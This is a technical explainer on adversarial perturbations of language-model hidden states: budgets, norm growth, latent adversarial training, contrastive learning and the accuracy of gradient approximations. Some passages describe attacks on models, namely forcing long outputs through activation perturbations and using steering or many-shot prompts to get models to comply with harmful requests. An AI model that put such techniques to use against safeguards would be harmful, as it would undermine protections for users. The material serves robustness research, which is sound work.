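Suppose the gradients at the four French tokens have lengths 4, 2, 2 and 1. The gradient for the whole sentence then has length √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. If the sentence has a single ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the tokens move by 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02, and the predicted rise in loss is 0.5. If each token has its own budget of 0.1, they all move by 0.1, and the predicted rise is 0.9.

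The second perturbation does more damage only because it is larger, with a total length of 0.2. Cutting each token's budget to 0.05 makes the total lengths equal, and the predicted rise falls to 0.45. For a given total length, a single shared budget always produces at least as large a rise to first order, because it puts more of the change where the gradient is large.

The effect of a budget also depends on the number of tokens. If all tokens move equally, a shared budget of 0.1 lets each token move by 0.05 in a four-token sentence but only 0.005 in a 400-token document. With a budget of 0.1 per token, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation grows with the square root of the number of tokens, from 0.2 to 2. Under a limit on each coordinate, the maximum length likewise grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank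 Householder Expansions* (2026) notes that a limit of ε per pixel allows a Euclidean length of 28ε on MNIST images, which have 28 × 28 pixels.

The choice of perturbation limit can change which training method looks best. The regulariser tested in that paper matched PGD training when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited to at most 2% of the image's, but was 35 percentage points behind when each pixel could change by up to 0.15.

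Padding needs no special treatment when the whole sentence shares one budget and the step follows the gradient, because the model ignores padding tokens and so their gradients are zero. But many multi-step methods start from random noise, which also lands on the padding. If a four-token sentence is padded to 40 tokens, noise spread evenly over all of them puts only about 32% of its norm on the real tokens. Setting the noise to zero at the padding and rescaling the rest fixes this.

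Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, argue that a single budget for the whole sequence is too rigid because some words matter more than others. Their method normalises each token's gradient separately, scales each token's perturbation by the ratio of its norm to the largest in the sentence, and then shrinks the result to fit a shared budget. It also stores the last perturbation for every word in the vocabulary and starts from it the next time the word appears.

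Li and Qiu's method raised the language model BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 80.9. FreeLB, an earlier method with one budget per sequence, is a fairer comparison. On the GLUE task RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary training, 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with Li and Qiu's method. On sentiment classification, FreeLB scored 93.4% and their method 93.7%. Because Li and Qiu changed both the starting point and the budget, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the budget.

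### Why ε has no fixed meaning inside a network

A pixel has a fixed range, so ε = 0.25 means a quarter of the way from black to white in any image. Hidden states have no such range. In a residual stream they usually grow with depth, because each layer adds a vector f to the running vector r, and

‖r + f‖² = ‖r‖² + 2r·f + ‖f‖².

The sum r + f is longer than r unless f points sufficiently against r, so the norm grows by default, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. In the paper's experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that controls for this growth.

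Norm growth varies widely between models. Over the layers analysed in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the norm grew by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean norm in LLaMA-3.2-1B rose from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so the numbering probably counts attention and feed-forward steps separately.

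A few extreme tokens can inflate the mean norm of a layer's hidden states. According to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), the norm at the first position peaks at 310 times the usual size in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 times in Gemma-3-12B. Otherwise, norms within a layer are fairly uniform. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured seven models and found that states differ mainly in direction.

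The direction of a hidden state also affects the layers that read the stream more than its length does. In most current language models, each layer first normalises its input by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, and one common version also subtracts the mean. If h is the last state before the final normalisation, multiplying it by ten therefore affects the output only through a tiny constant in the denominator.

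Earlier in the network, this holds only roughly. If h becomes ten times longer, the next layer receives the same normalised input and computes the same output, but adds it to a much longer vector. The output therefore changes the vector's direction less, which can change the final prediction.

The angle by which a perturbation turns the state is thus a better measure of its size than ε. If δ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the state, it turns a state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees and one of length 100 by 0.57 degrees. At the last state, the ℓ2 step is always perpendicular to h, because stretching h does not change the loss there and the gradient therefore has no component along h. A state ten times as long also has a gradient one tenth as large.

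A model trained with a fixed ε can weaken the perturbation by enlarging its states, just as a network without normalisation can. If its embeddings and layer outputs all become ten times larger, its predictions stay the same but the perturbation has about 90% less effect.

Natural changes to a text give a sense of scale for ε. *Latent Undertow* (2026) replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard and measured how far the state at the affected token turned. The average turn ranged from 43 to 56 degrees across three models and their layers, with almost no change in length. Turning a state of length 100 by 50 degrees moves it by about 85, so ε = 1 is tiny by comparison. But the typo also changes the token at that position, which may account for much of the turn.

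### Budgets that follow the state

Normalising the embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did for film reviews, fixes the scale at the input but not in deeper layers. A more general solution is to limit the perturbation to a fraction of the hidden state's norm, as in *Steerable by Design*. With a fraction of 0.1, the perturbation rotates the state by at most about 5.7 degrees at any layer.

Applying this fraction to each token's state separately, rather than to the whole sequence, prevents one very long state from inflating the budget for the others. If the first of 100 tokens has a state of length 310 and the rest have states of length 1, a budget of 1% of the whole matrix's length is 3.1, about three times the length of an ordinary state. Without the first token, the budget would be 0.1.

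Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, specify the angle directly. To turn a state a by an angle α toward a direction d, they compute

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u,

where u is the part of d at right angles to a, rescaled to length 1. The new state has exactly the same length as the old one. They applied such rotations near the start of six language models and measured the change close to the end. Small rotations had almost no effect. To change what one model wrote, for example by making it describe a stranger as poor, they used 20 to 30 degrees.

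Even perturbations of the same angle can do different amounts of damage. The most responsive directions changed the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that the starting point also mattered. Small changes barely altered the output inside large stable regions, but altered it sharply at their borders.

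Another approach is to measure how far attacks on the input move each layer's states. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, did this for image classifiers already adversarially trained on their inputs. For each layer, they recorded the largest change in any coordinate when an attack altered the image, averaged this over the test images, and set the layer's ℓ∞ budget in proportion to that average. They then attacked the hidden states directly with PGD.

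Accuracy was lower under attacks on hidden states than under attacks on the image, and it generally fell with depth before recovering in the last layers. A robust classifier can have fragile later layers because its early layers can dampen a change to the image before it reaches them. The way the budget was set also contributes to the result, since an image attack moves only some coordinates by the maximum, whereas the hidden-state attack can move all of them by the maximum at once.

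Kumari and colleagues then trained the classifiers briefly on perturbations of both the image and one hidden layer. They compared this latent adversarial training (LAT) with further training on perturbed images alone. Two passes through CIFAR-10 with LAT raised accuracy under a ten-step image attack from 47.12% to 53.84%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 87.27% to 87.80%. Gaussian noise at the hidden layer did not improve accuracy under attack, which was 46.99%. Using a single FGSM step instead of PGD at the hidden layer raised it to only 48.83%.

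The method raised accuracy under attack by four to six percentage points on three image datasets, but by only half a point on MNIST, where it was already near 94%. On a subset of ImageNet, the method lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two points. These classifiers were small by current standards. The budgets do not carry over to text, but the same calibration could work for a language model, with typos or synonyms in place of image attacks.

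### How much one position controls

If the size of the perturbation is not limited, changing the vector at a single position is enough to force a long output. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested this on models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He chose random context and target tokens, then optimised a perturbation just after the embedding layer for 300 steps. In Pythia-1.4B, changing one position forced about 120 target tokens in half the attempts.

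The number of output tokens that the perturbation could force was proportional to both the number of positions changed and the fraction of coordinates used. In the Pythia models, forcing each token required controlling about 15 to 25 coordinates. Replacing input tokens was much less effective. In the smallest Pythia model, forcing one output token took about eight replacements, while perturbing one position could force 24 tokens.

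The "scaling laws" in the title concern how many coordinates are changed, not by how much. Fort did not limit the perturbation's norm and left such limits to future work, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a small ε.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) optimised one input vector until a model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of text from it, more than in earlier work. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that many such results do not hold when the model generates the text by itself. In three Llama models, about 99% of the tokens were right under teacher forcing, but almost none were in free generation, because the errors fell on the first two tokens and caused the rest to go wrong. A low loss on a target text therefore does not guarantee that the model will generate it.

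Tarasov and colleagues avoided this by adding target tokens one at a time and continuing only after a perfect match. With this method, a single vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,438 tokens on average, and Pythia-1.4B 430. The Pythia figure is over three times Fort's, but the targets came from books, which a language model can partly predict without the vector.

The two results are close when measured in bits. Fort's 120 random tokens, drawn from a list of about 50,000, amount to roughly 1,900 bits. For the book passages, the optimised vector supplied about 1,640 bits that the model could not predict by itself. Both are about 5% to 6% of what 2,048 16-bit numbers could hold.

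More layers also allow more control. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and repaired them with brief training. The number of tokens that one vector could encode rose steadily with the number of layers kept.

### States that no input produces

A common objection to hidden-state attacks is that many perturbed states correspond to no input. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) show that prompts produce only separate points in the space of hidden states and that, under mild assumptions about the model, a state shifted by a steering vector has zero probability of matching one of those points exactly.

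Researchers searched token by token in three small models for a prompt of the same length as the original that would produce the steered states, but the search failed at the first token every time. Choosing the nearest token at each position usually rebuilt the original prompt, which produced the ordinary answer instead of the steered one. Prompts with 32 to 64 examples of harmful answers got a model to comply with harmful requests, as steering had, but these prompts moved the model's states further from the steered ones.

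The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because even a change of one billionth almost certainly moves a hidden state to a point that no prompt can reach. Mishra and colleagues leave open the practical question of whether some prompt comes close enough to cause the same behaviour.

The usual defense of including unreachable states is that they make the test stricter. If the loss stays low throughout the region the budget allows around h, it also stays low for every input whose states fall inside that region, including inputs nobody has thought of. A failure inside the region proves less, because the state that causes it may be unreachable. For example, Mishra and colleagues tested a model hardened by LAT that resisted a simple prompt attack but still failed when they steered its activations.

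The reply holds only for perturbations within the budget, and only if the test finds the worst one. A typo that turns a state by 50 degrees is far outside a region that allows 5.7 degrees. The typo also changes the states at later positions, which a test that perturbs one token does not cover. One gradient step can miss the worst point in the region, so a model that passes the test may still fail elsewhere within the budget.

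The objection does not apply to some systems. Fort points out that some models receive images or retrieved documents as vectors rather than tokens. Someone who controls those vectors can perturb them directly, as can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights.

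## Perturbed hidden states as a way to make text and training examples

A perturbed hidden state can be useful even if no input produces it. A model can learn from the state directly, as in the method of Lee and colleagues, or a decoder can turn it into a new sentence. Decoding is harder to control, because small perturbations often leave the sentence unchanged and larger ones can change what it is about.

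### Imposters and distant targets

Lee and colleagues' method, CLAPS (contrastive learning with adversarial perturbations), addresses exposure bias, a weakness of teacher forcing. The decoder never has to continue from its own mistakes during training, but it must when it generates text.

Contrastive learning trains a model to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Here a matching pair is a source sentence and its correct output. The easiest way to get mismatched pairs is to combine the source with the outputs of other examples in the same batch. But those outputs are usually unrelated to the source, and a pretrained model can distinguish many of them from the correct output without contrastive training. CLAPS makes harder examples by perturbing the decoder's states for the correct output.

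Let H contain the last decoder states of the target tokens, one vector of 512 numbers per token, and let g be the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to H. The negative example, or imposter, is

H̃ = H − ε g/‖g‖₂.

This is the ℓ2 fast gradient step in the form Miyato and colleagues use for film reviews. As written, the formula sets one perturbation budget for the whole sentence, so the tokens the model is least sure of tend to move furthest.

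A positive example, or distant target, should keep the meaning of the correct output but lie far from the source sentence. CLAPS builds it in two stages:

1. Compute H̄ = H − η c/‖c‖₂, where c is the gradient of the contrastive objective. This step makes the output's vector less similar to the source's.
2. Compute Ĥ = H̄ − η f/‖f‖₂, where f is the gradient, at H̄, of the KL divergence between the original token probabilities and those that H̄ gives. This step brings the probabilities back toward their original values.

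Stage 1 has already moved the states, so this method avoids the zero gradient of the KL divergence at which virtual adversarial training starts. Stopping after one step matters because the divergence is zero at H, so minimising it fully would normally undo stage 1. A single step mainly corrects the directions that affect the probabilities most and probably leaves much of the remaining displacement in place.

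The perturbations that produce the imposter and the distant target differ mainly in direction. Lee and colleagues describe the imposter's perturbation as small and the distant target's as large, but they set both ε and η to 3 for translation and to 1 for summarisation. η is larger only for question generation, where it is 3 and ε is 1.

To see what the perturbed states represent, Lee and colleagues applied the output layer to them and took the most likely token at each position. For one Romanian sentence, the reference translation is "Hillary's struggle was more attractive". The distant target decodes to "Hilary's fight was more attractive", and the imposter to "Thearies' battle fight has attractive appealing".

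The distant target is a good paraphrase. The imposter is ungrammatical, but "battle" and "fight" are both reasonable substitutes for "struggle". The imposter step lowers the probability of one reference translation, so it can shift probability to synonyms as well as to errors. The output layer chooses each token separately, so two synonyms can appear side by side. Some imposters may therefore train the model against words that would have been correct.

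### Training on the perturbed states

To compare whole sentences, CLAPS passes each state through a small extra layer and averages the results over the positions. This gives one vector for the source, z(x), and one for the output, z(y). Their similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between them. For imposters, training maximises

log [exp(sim(z(x), z(y))/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z(x), zₖ)/τ)],

where the sum runs over the imposter and the other outputs in the batch, and τ is 0.1. A second term of the same form has the distant target in place of the correct output. The full objective adds both terms to the ordinary log-likelihood and subtracts the KL divergence from stage 2, all with equal weight. After training, Lee and colleagues remove the extra layer and generate text as usual.

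The small value of τ makes similar negatives count far more than dissimilar ones. Suppose the imposter has a similarity of 0.8 to the source and 16 unrelated outputs have 0.2 each. The imposter contributes e⁸ ≈ 2,981 to the sum, and the others together contribute 16e² ≈ 118. The imposter makes up 96% of the sum, so training concentrates on it.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on T5-small, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. The tasks were translating Romanian to English, summarizing BBC articles in one sentence (XSum), and writing a question given a paragraph and the answer (SQuAD). BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how many words or word sequences the output shares with a reference text.

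| Training | Romanian–English (BLEU) | XSum (ROUGE-1) | SQuAD (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.43 | 36.10 | 21.00 |
| Contrast with the batch's other outputs | 32.03 | 36.34 | 20.91 |
| Imposters only | 32.55 | 37.72 | 21.25 |
| Distant targets only | 33.50 | 37.49 | 21.38 |
| Both | 33.96 | 37.89 | 21.55 |

In translation, most of the gain came from the distant targets. Imposters alone added 0.12 points, less than adding random noise to the word embeddings, which gave a score of 32.99. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, so a gain of 0.12 may be due to chance.

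On XSum, imposters alone gave 1.62 points of the total 1.79-point gain and distant targets alone gave 1.39, so the model seems to learn much the same thing from both there. It is also unclear how much of the benefit of distant targets comes from the contrast, because CLAPS also trains the model to lower the KL divergence at the perturbed states, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

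The method also helped without pretraining, raising the translation score from 25.34 to 27.61 BLEU. In a blind comparison of 20 summaries and 20 questions, 70% of the human judges preferred the CLAPS summaries to those of the ordinary model, and 85% preferred its questions. The trained model still made factual errors. For example, it reported that a large avalanche had hit parts of England when the article, which was about snow, had mentioned only a high avalanche risk.

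Later work got better results without perturbing hidden states. In *CONT*, An, Feng and colleagues (2022) took negative examples from the model's own outputs, so that it trained on mistakes it actually makes. They also replaced the contrastive loss with one that ranks examples by quality, and used the learned similarity when choosing an output. The translation scores below use the same scale as Lee and colleagues' separate BLEU-4 column, where ordinary fine-tuning scores 28.21.

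| Negative examples | Loss | Romanian–English | XSum (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPS perturbations | Original | 29.41 | 37.89 |
| Model's own outputs | Original | 29.64 | – |
| Other outputs in the batch | Ranking | 29.86 | 37.76 |
| Model's own outputs and the batch's | Ranking | 30.91 | 39.66 |

With the ranking loss, unrelated sentences from the batch did about as well as CLAPS. With the original loss, the model's own outputs beat the perturbed states by only 0.23 points. Much of the improvement over CLAPS therefore came from the loss rather than from better negative examples. But perturbed states have the advantage of needing no text generation during training.

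### How good the linear step is before the output layer

Lee and colleagues say they linearise the log-likelihood because exact minimisation over δ is intractable for deep networks. In their equations, however, the perturbation comes after the deep part of the network. Each perturbed state h + δ goes directly into softmax(W(h + δ) + b), so it affects only the prediction at its own position.

The linear estimate therefore never overstates the rise in loss, and its error has a simple upper limit. Lee and colleagues do not state either result; both are deduced here, starting from their equations.

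For one position, let s = W(h + δ) + b be the token scores and y the correct token. The loss is

ℓ = log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − s_y.

Its Hessian with respect to the scores is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any vector v,

vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ)².

The right-hand side is the variance of a random quantity that equals vⱼ with probability pⱼ. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the scores, a standard result that also appears in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023). Convexity carries over to δ because the scores are a linear function of δ plus a constant, and to the whole sentence because its loss is a sum over positions. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so

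L(H + δ) ≥ L(H) + g·δ,

where g is now the gradient of the loss. The true rise is therefore at least as large as the linear estimate.

The variance also limits the error. A quantity confined to an interval of width r has a variance of at most r²/4. If v has length 1, its largest and smallest coordinates differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most ½. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives this proof, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the constant ½ holds for every ℓp norm and cannot be lowered.

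With respect to δ, the Hessian at one position is Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ½‖W‖², where the spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Under a single ℓ2 budget, the squared lengths of the perturbations at all positions add up to at most ε². The second-order term of the loss is therefore at most

½ · ½‖W‖² · ε² = ¼ε²‖W‖².

The curvature limit holds at every point, so by Taylor's theorem this bound applies to the entire error. The fast gradient step raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₂, and no perturbation within the budget can raise it by more than ε‖g‖₂ + ¼ε²‖W‖². The step therefore falls short of the worst case by at most ¼ε²‖W‖².

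Suppose there are only two tokens, with output weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the correct one has probability 0.8. The gradient has length 0.4 and ‖W‖² is 2. With ε = 0.5, the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.2, the upper limit is 0.325, and the actual rise is 0.295.

For a real vocabulary, this limit can be very loose. If W has 512 columns and 32,000 rows of norm 1, ‖W‖² is at least 32,000/512 = 62.5. With the translation budget of ε = 3, the limit on the error is then at least 140.

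The same variance argument gives a tighter limit. Let D be the largest distance between any two rows of W. The curvature along any direction of length 1 is the variance of the rows' projections onto that direction. The projections lie in an interval no wider than D, so the error is at most ε²D²/8. Rows of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the error for the whole sentence is at most 4.5 with ε = 3 and at most 0.045 with ε = 0.3. The linear step is therefore very accurate here for small budgets, but a better step may exist for a budget of 3.

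The exact problem can be hard even when the loss is convex, because a convex function can have several local maxima within the budget. But convexity makes a given perturbation easy to improve. One can compute the gradient at the perturbed states and take a new full-length step from H in that direction. The tangent inequality guarantees that the loss does not fall, and each repetition needs only the output layer.

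A closely related problem has an exact answer. The smallest ℓ2 change that makes another token j as likely as the currently preferred token y has length

[(w_y − wⱼ)·h + b_y − bⱼ] / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂,

where w_y and wⱼ are rows of W. Taking the minimum over all j gives the smallest change that can alter the model's choice at that position.

Lee and colleagues' reason for linearising would be sound if they applied the perturbation deeper in the decoder, before further attention layers. Convexity can fail even if only a normalisation step separates the perturbation from the output layer. Stage 1 of the distant target is also a harder problem because its objective includes a nonlinear layer and a cosine.

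### Decoding a perturbed encoder state

Other methods generate a new sentence from the perturbed state. An encoder turns the text into a vector z, a classifier takes z as input, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the text from z. The experimenter moves z along a gradient of the classifier's loss and decodes the result.

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation*, did this with Yelp reviews cut to 30 word pieces. Both the encoder and the decoder were small recurrent networks. They took one FGSM step toward the opposite sentiment,

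z′ = z − ε sign(∇L),

where L is the loss for the opposite label, and decoded z′. More reviews changed class as ε grew, and Hsieh and colleagues found one step sufficient.

Human raters found the decoded sentences more readable than those from the word-replacement attack of Papernot and colleagues, by 0.63 to 0.37 on a relative scale. The decoded sentences were also more typical of the reviews, with a log perplexity of 4.8 against 6.1 under a language model trained on the reviews (lower is more typical).

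It is less clear whether the sentences really fooled the classifier. An adversarial review should keep its sentiment for human readers, but raters assigned the original sentiment to only 46.6% of the decoded reviews. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the sentiment was unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a figure below half. In one example, the staff of a tyre company went from "knowledgeable" to "not knowledgeable", so a classifier would be right to rate the review as less positive.

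The same doubt applies to their test on Amazon's commercial sentiment service, whose internals they could not see. Its accuracy fell from 77% on the original reviews to 61% on the altered ones, but some of the labels counted as errors may have been correct for the altered reviews.

*On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* applied the FGSM step to news stories in four categories, using a pretrained BERT encoder and a recurrent decoder. With ε = 0.05, the attack changed the predicted category of about 33% of science and technology stories, 28% of sports, 25% of business and 15% of world news.

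The decoder altered the stories even without a perturbation. It reconstructed a report on American cyclists winning Olympic medals as a story about Indian cricket, and one on sanctions against rebels in Burundi as a story about Israeli troops in Gaza. An attack counted as successful if the classifier put the unperturbed reconstruction in the original category and the perturbed one in another. A success therefore shows that the perturbation affected the category, but the resulting text is not a slightly altered version of the original story.

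Changing the meaning is the goal in style transfer, which rewrites a text with a different sentiment or tone. Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, repeatedly update z by

z ← z − w ∇L,

where L is the classifier's loss for the desired style. They do not normalise the gradient, so the steps usually get smaller as the classifier approaches the desired answer. The method tries several starting values of the weight w, from small to large, reduces w after each step, and stops when the classifier is close enough to the target.

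On Yelp reviews, 95.4% of the rewritten sentences had the desired sentiment according to a separate classifier. The best earlier system reached 95.2%, but its sentences were less fluent and overlapped less with human rewrites (22.8 BLEU against 24.6). On image captions, an earlier system was better at changing the style (95.5% against 92.3%). Because only the classifier determines the direction, the same method could change the sentiment of beer reviews on five aspects at once, such as taste and aroma, with 87% to 91% accuracy on each.

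Wang and colleagues also decoded one sentence with a range of weights:

| Weight w | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | really good service and food. |
| 2 | very good service and food. |
| 3 | very good food but service is terrible! |
| 4 | not good food and service is terrible! |
| 5 | bad service and food! |
| 6 | very terrible service and food! |

The smallest edit, at weight 1, left the original sentence unchanged. Larger edits sometimes added content that was not in the source. For example, an edit at weight 5 that turned a lukewarm negative review positive also added a "delicious appetizer". Wang and colleagues report that the method sometimes adds phrases that fit the desired style but serve no purpose, or picks up unrelated biases in the data.

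### Why decoding undoes or distorts a perturbation

A decoder has to choose words, so it divides the space of vectors into regions, and all vectors in a region decode to the same text. A perturbation that keeps the vector in its original region therefore doesn't change the decoded text. Encoding that text again gives the original z, so the classifier returns its original prediction.

For decoders that choose each token with a linear map, the formula for the smallest change gives the distance to the nearest boundary. Zhongyao Wang (2026), in *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?*, measured a median distance of 5.6 in one text autoencoder with 512 coordinates per token. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate has a length of about 22.6, four times that distance, but it did not reduce the share of tokens recovered correctly because very little of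 it points toward any particular boundary. In four text decoders, moving each vector toward its nearest boundary changed 47% to 77% of the tokens, while random changes of the same length changed almost none.

The classifier and the decoder can depend on different directions in z, so the classifier's gradient may not point toward one of the decoder's boundaries. A gradient step can therefore reverse the classifier's prediction without changing the decoded text.

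Some decoders learn to remove perturbations. *Segment-Level Diffusion* (2024) follows Miyato and colleagues in adding worst-case noise to the vectors during training, so that small changes do not affect the text. The autoencoder in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) still reconstructed text with about 0.92 accuracy under moderate noise. In *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025), a model that reasons in sentence vectors resisted noise better when it decoded each vector into text and encoded it again. This robustness helps in generating reliable text, but it makes it harder to turn a small perturbation into an adversarial sentence.

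When a perturbation crosses a boundary, at least one whole word changes. A decoder that generates one word at a time then continues from the new word, so the rest of the sentence can drift. Several of Hsieh and colleagues' examples fit this pattern. One review begins like the original, which is about children's classes, but ends by describing a wedding. CLAPS avoids this drift when decoding its examples because it has a separate state for each token and computes every state from the correct earlier words.

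A common safeguard is to check each sentence after decoding. In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) move the encoder's vector by gradient descent, using a substitute classifier and a learned estimate of how many words will change. They decode every candidate and test it on the real classifier. Of the candidates it misclassifies, they keep the one with the fewest changed words.

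Counting words does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. The method changed "nokia plots enterprise move" to "nokia steers enterprise move", which has a similar meaning, but it also changed "sony shrinking the ps" to "sony blames the indies cross", which has a different one.

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) searches for paraphrases that make a model mark the wrong part of an image. It uses reinforcement learning instead of a gradient to move through an autoencoder's vector space, then filters the decoded paraphrases with a language model and a measure of sentence similarity to check that they keep the original meaning. The researchers labelled 310 pairs by hand, and about a third of those that the best filter accepted were not valid paraphrases.

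## How large the approximation's error is in deep networks

The loss is convex in the hidden state just before the output layer, and the error of the linear approximation there has a simple upper bound. For hidden states in earlier layers, the loss can curve upward in some directions and downward in others, and every layer between the perturbed state and the output adds to the error.

### The second-order term and the remainder

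For a smooth loss, Taylor's theorem gives

L(h + δ) = L(h) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ + R(δ),

where H is now the Hessian of the loss at h. The linear approximation keeps the first two terms, so its error is ½δᵀHδ plus the remainder R(δ). If the Hessian changes by at most c per unit of distance on the way from h to h + δ, the remainder is at most c‖δ‖³/6 in size.

Zhang and Wang (2026) used this split to study transformers in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They estimated c from the curvature at three points along each path. The resulting bound on the remainder held in 82% of cases in GPT-2, a small 12-layer language model, and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The exceptions do not contradict the theorem, because three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest.

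Let δ = εu, where u has length 1. The linear term grows in proportion to ε, the second-order term to ε², and the bound on the remainder to ε³. Suppose g has length 5 and the curvature along it, uᵀHu, is 20. For a gradient step with ε = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.5 and the second-order term is 0.1, or 20% of the prediction. The second-order term is 2% of the prediction at ε = 0.01 and 200% at ε = 1.

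The gradient step can produce a strong perturbation even when the linear estimate of the loss is wrong. If the estimate is off by at most e everywhere within the budget, the loss after the step is at most 2e below the worst case, because the step may raise the loss by e less than predicted and some other perturbation may raise it by e more than the linear maximum.

### How each layer adds curvature

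Suppose the downstream network consists of n layers followed by the loss function. To first order, the perturbation δ reaches layer j as a deviation dⱼ, which is δ multiplied by the first-derivative matrices of all the layers before j. Let qⱼ be the second derivative of layer j's output along dⱼ, and let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Applying the chain rule twice gives

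δᵀHδ = g₁·q₁ + g₂·q₂ + … + gₙ·qₙ + q,

where q is the curvature of the loss function itself along the deviation that reaches it.

So each layer adds one term to the error, and its size depends on the layer's curvature, how much the earlier layers have amplified the perturbation, and how much of the term the later layers pass on. Amplification by the earlier layers matters most because qⱼ is quadratic in dⱼ, so doubling the deviation quadruples the term. A linear layer adds no term of its own but can enlarge the terms of later layers. Terms of opposite sign partly cancel.

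A toy network with a single coordinate makes the growth concrete. Let every layer turn a deviation d into 1.2d + 0.1d². After n layers the linear part is 1.2ⁿd, and the second-order part divided by the linear part is

d(1.2ⁿ − 1)/2.4.

The table gives this ratio for a starting deviation of 0.1, together with two variants in which the factor 1.2 becomes 1 or 0.8.

| Layers | Factor 1.2 | Factor 1 | Factor 0.8 |
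|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 33% | 12% | 5.8% |
| 24 | 327% | 24% | 6.2% |

With a factor of 0.8, the ratio never exceeds 6.25% at any depth. Depth therefore increases the error mainly by amplifying the deviation. In the 24-layer network with a factor of 1.2, the last four layers contribute more than half of the second-order term because the deviation is largest there.

With enough amplification, the second-order term also stops estimating the error accurately. After 12 layers with an amplification factor of 1.2, the linear estimate of the deviation is 0.89, the second-order estimate is 1.19, and the exact value is 1.30. After 24 layers, the linear estimate is 7.9 and the exact value is about 10²⁷, because nothing in the toy network limits the growth.

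A transformer is less extreme because it normalises the input to each layer, its attention weights cannot exceed 1, and its layers do not all curve in the same direction. In the experiments in *Chaos in reason*, perturbations grew in the early layers and shrank in the last ones, so no single growth factor describes a whole model. Zhang and Wang give no error limit for an entire transformer, because the growth factors of successive layers can multiply.

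### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Attention can make the linear estimate fail badly even within one layer. When a token attends to two positions, the softmax gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first position's score minus the second's. This function is S-shaped and almost flat at both ends.

At s = −6, the weight and its slope are both about 0.0025. If s rises by 6, the linear estimate of the increase in weight is 0.015. The weight actually rises to 0.5, an increase of 0.4975, which is about 34 times the estimate. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.059, because the curvature at s = −6 is also tiny.

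For small changes the estimate is close, only about 5% too low if s rises by 0.1. But the small gradient also affects which perturbation the method picks. An ℓ2 gradient step changes a saturated score very little, even when a somewhat larger change to that score would do more damage than any other perturbation within the budget.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They compared gradient estimates with the true effects of replacing parts of the model's internal state. Many of the parts whose effects the estimates missed were queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. Their remedy recomputes the softmax exactly and linearises only what comes after it. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

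The relative error can also be large when effects cancel. A hidden state can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read it. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too small.

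To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeated the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaged the absolute values of the estimates. The missed effects this recovered included three that stood out. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. In the third there was no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

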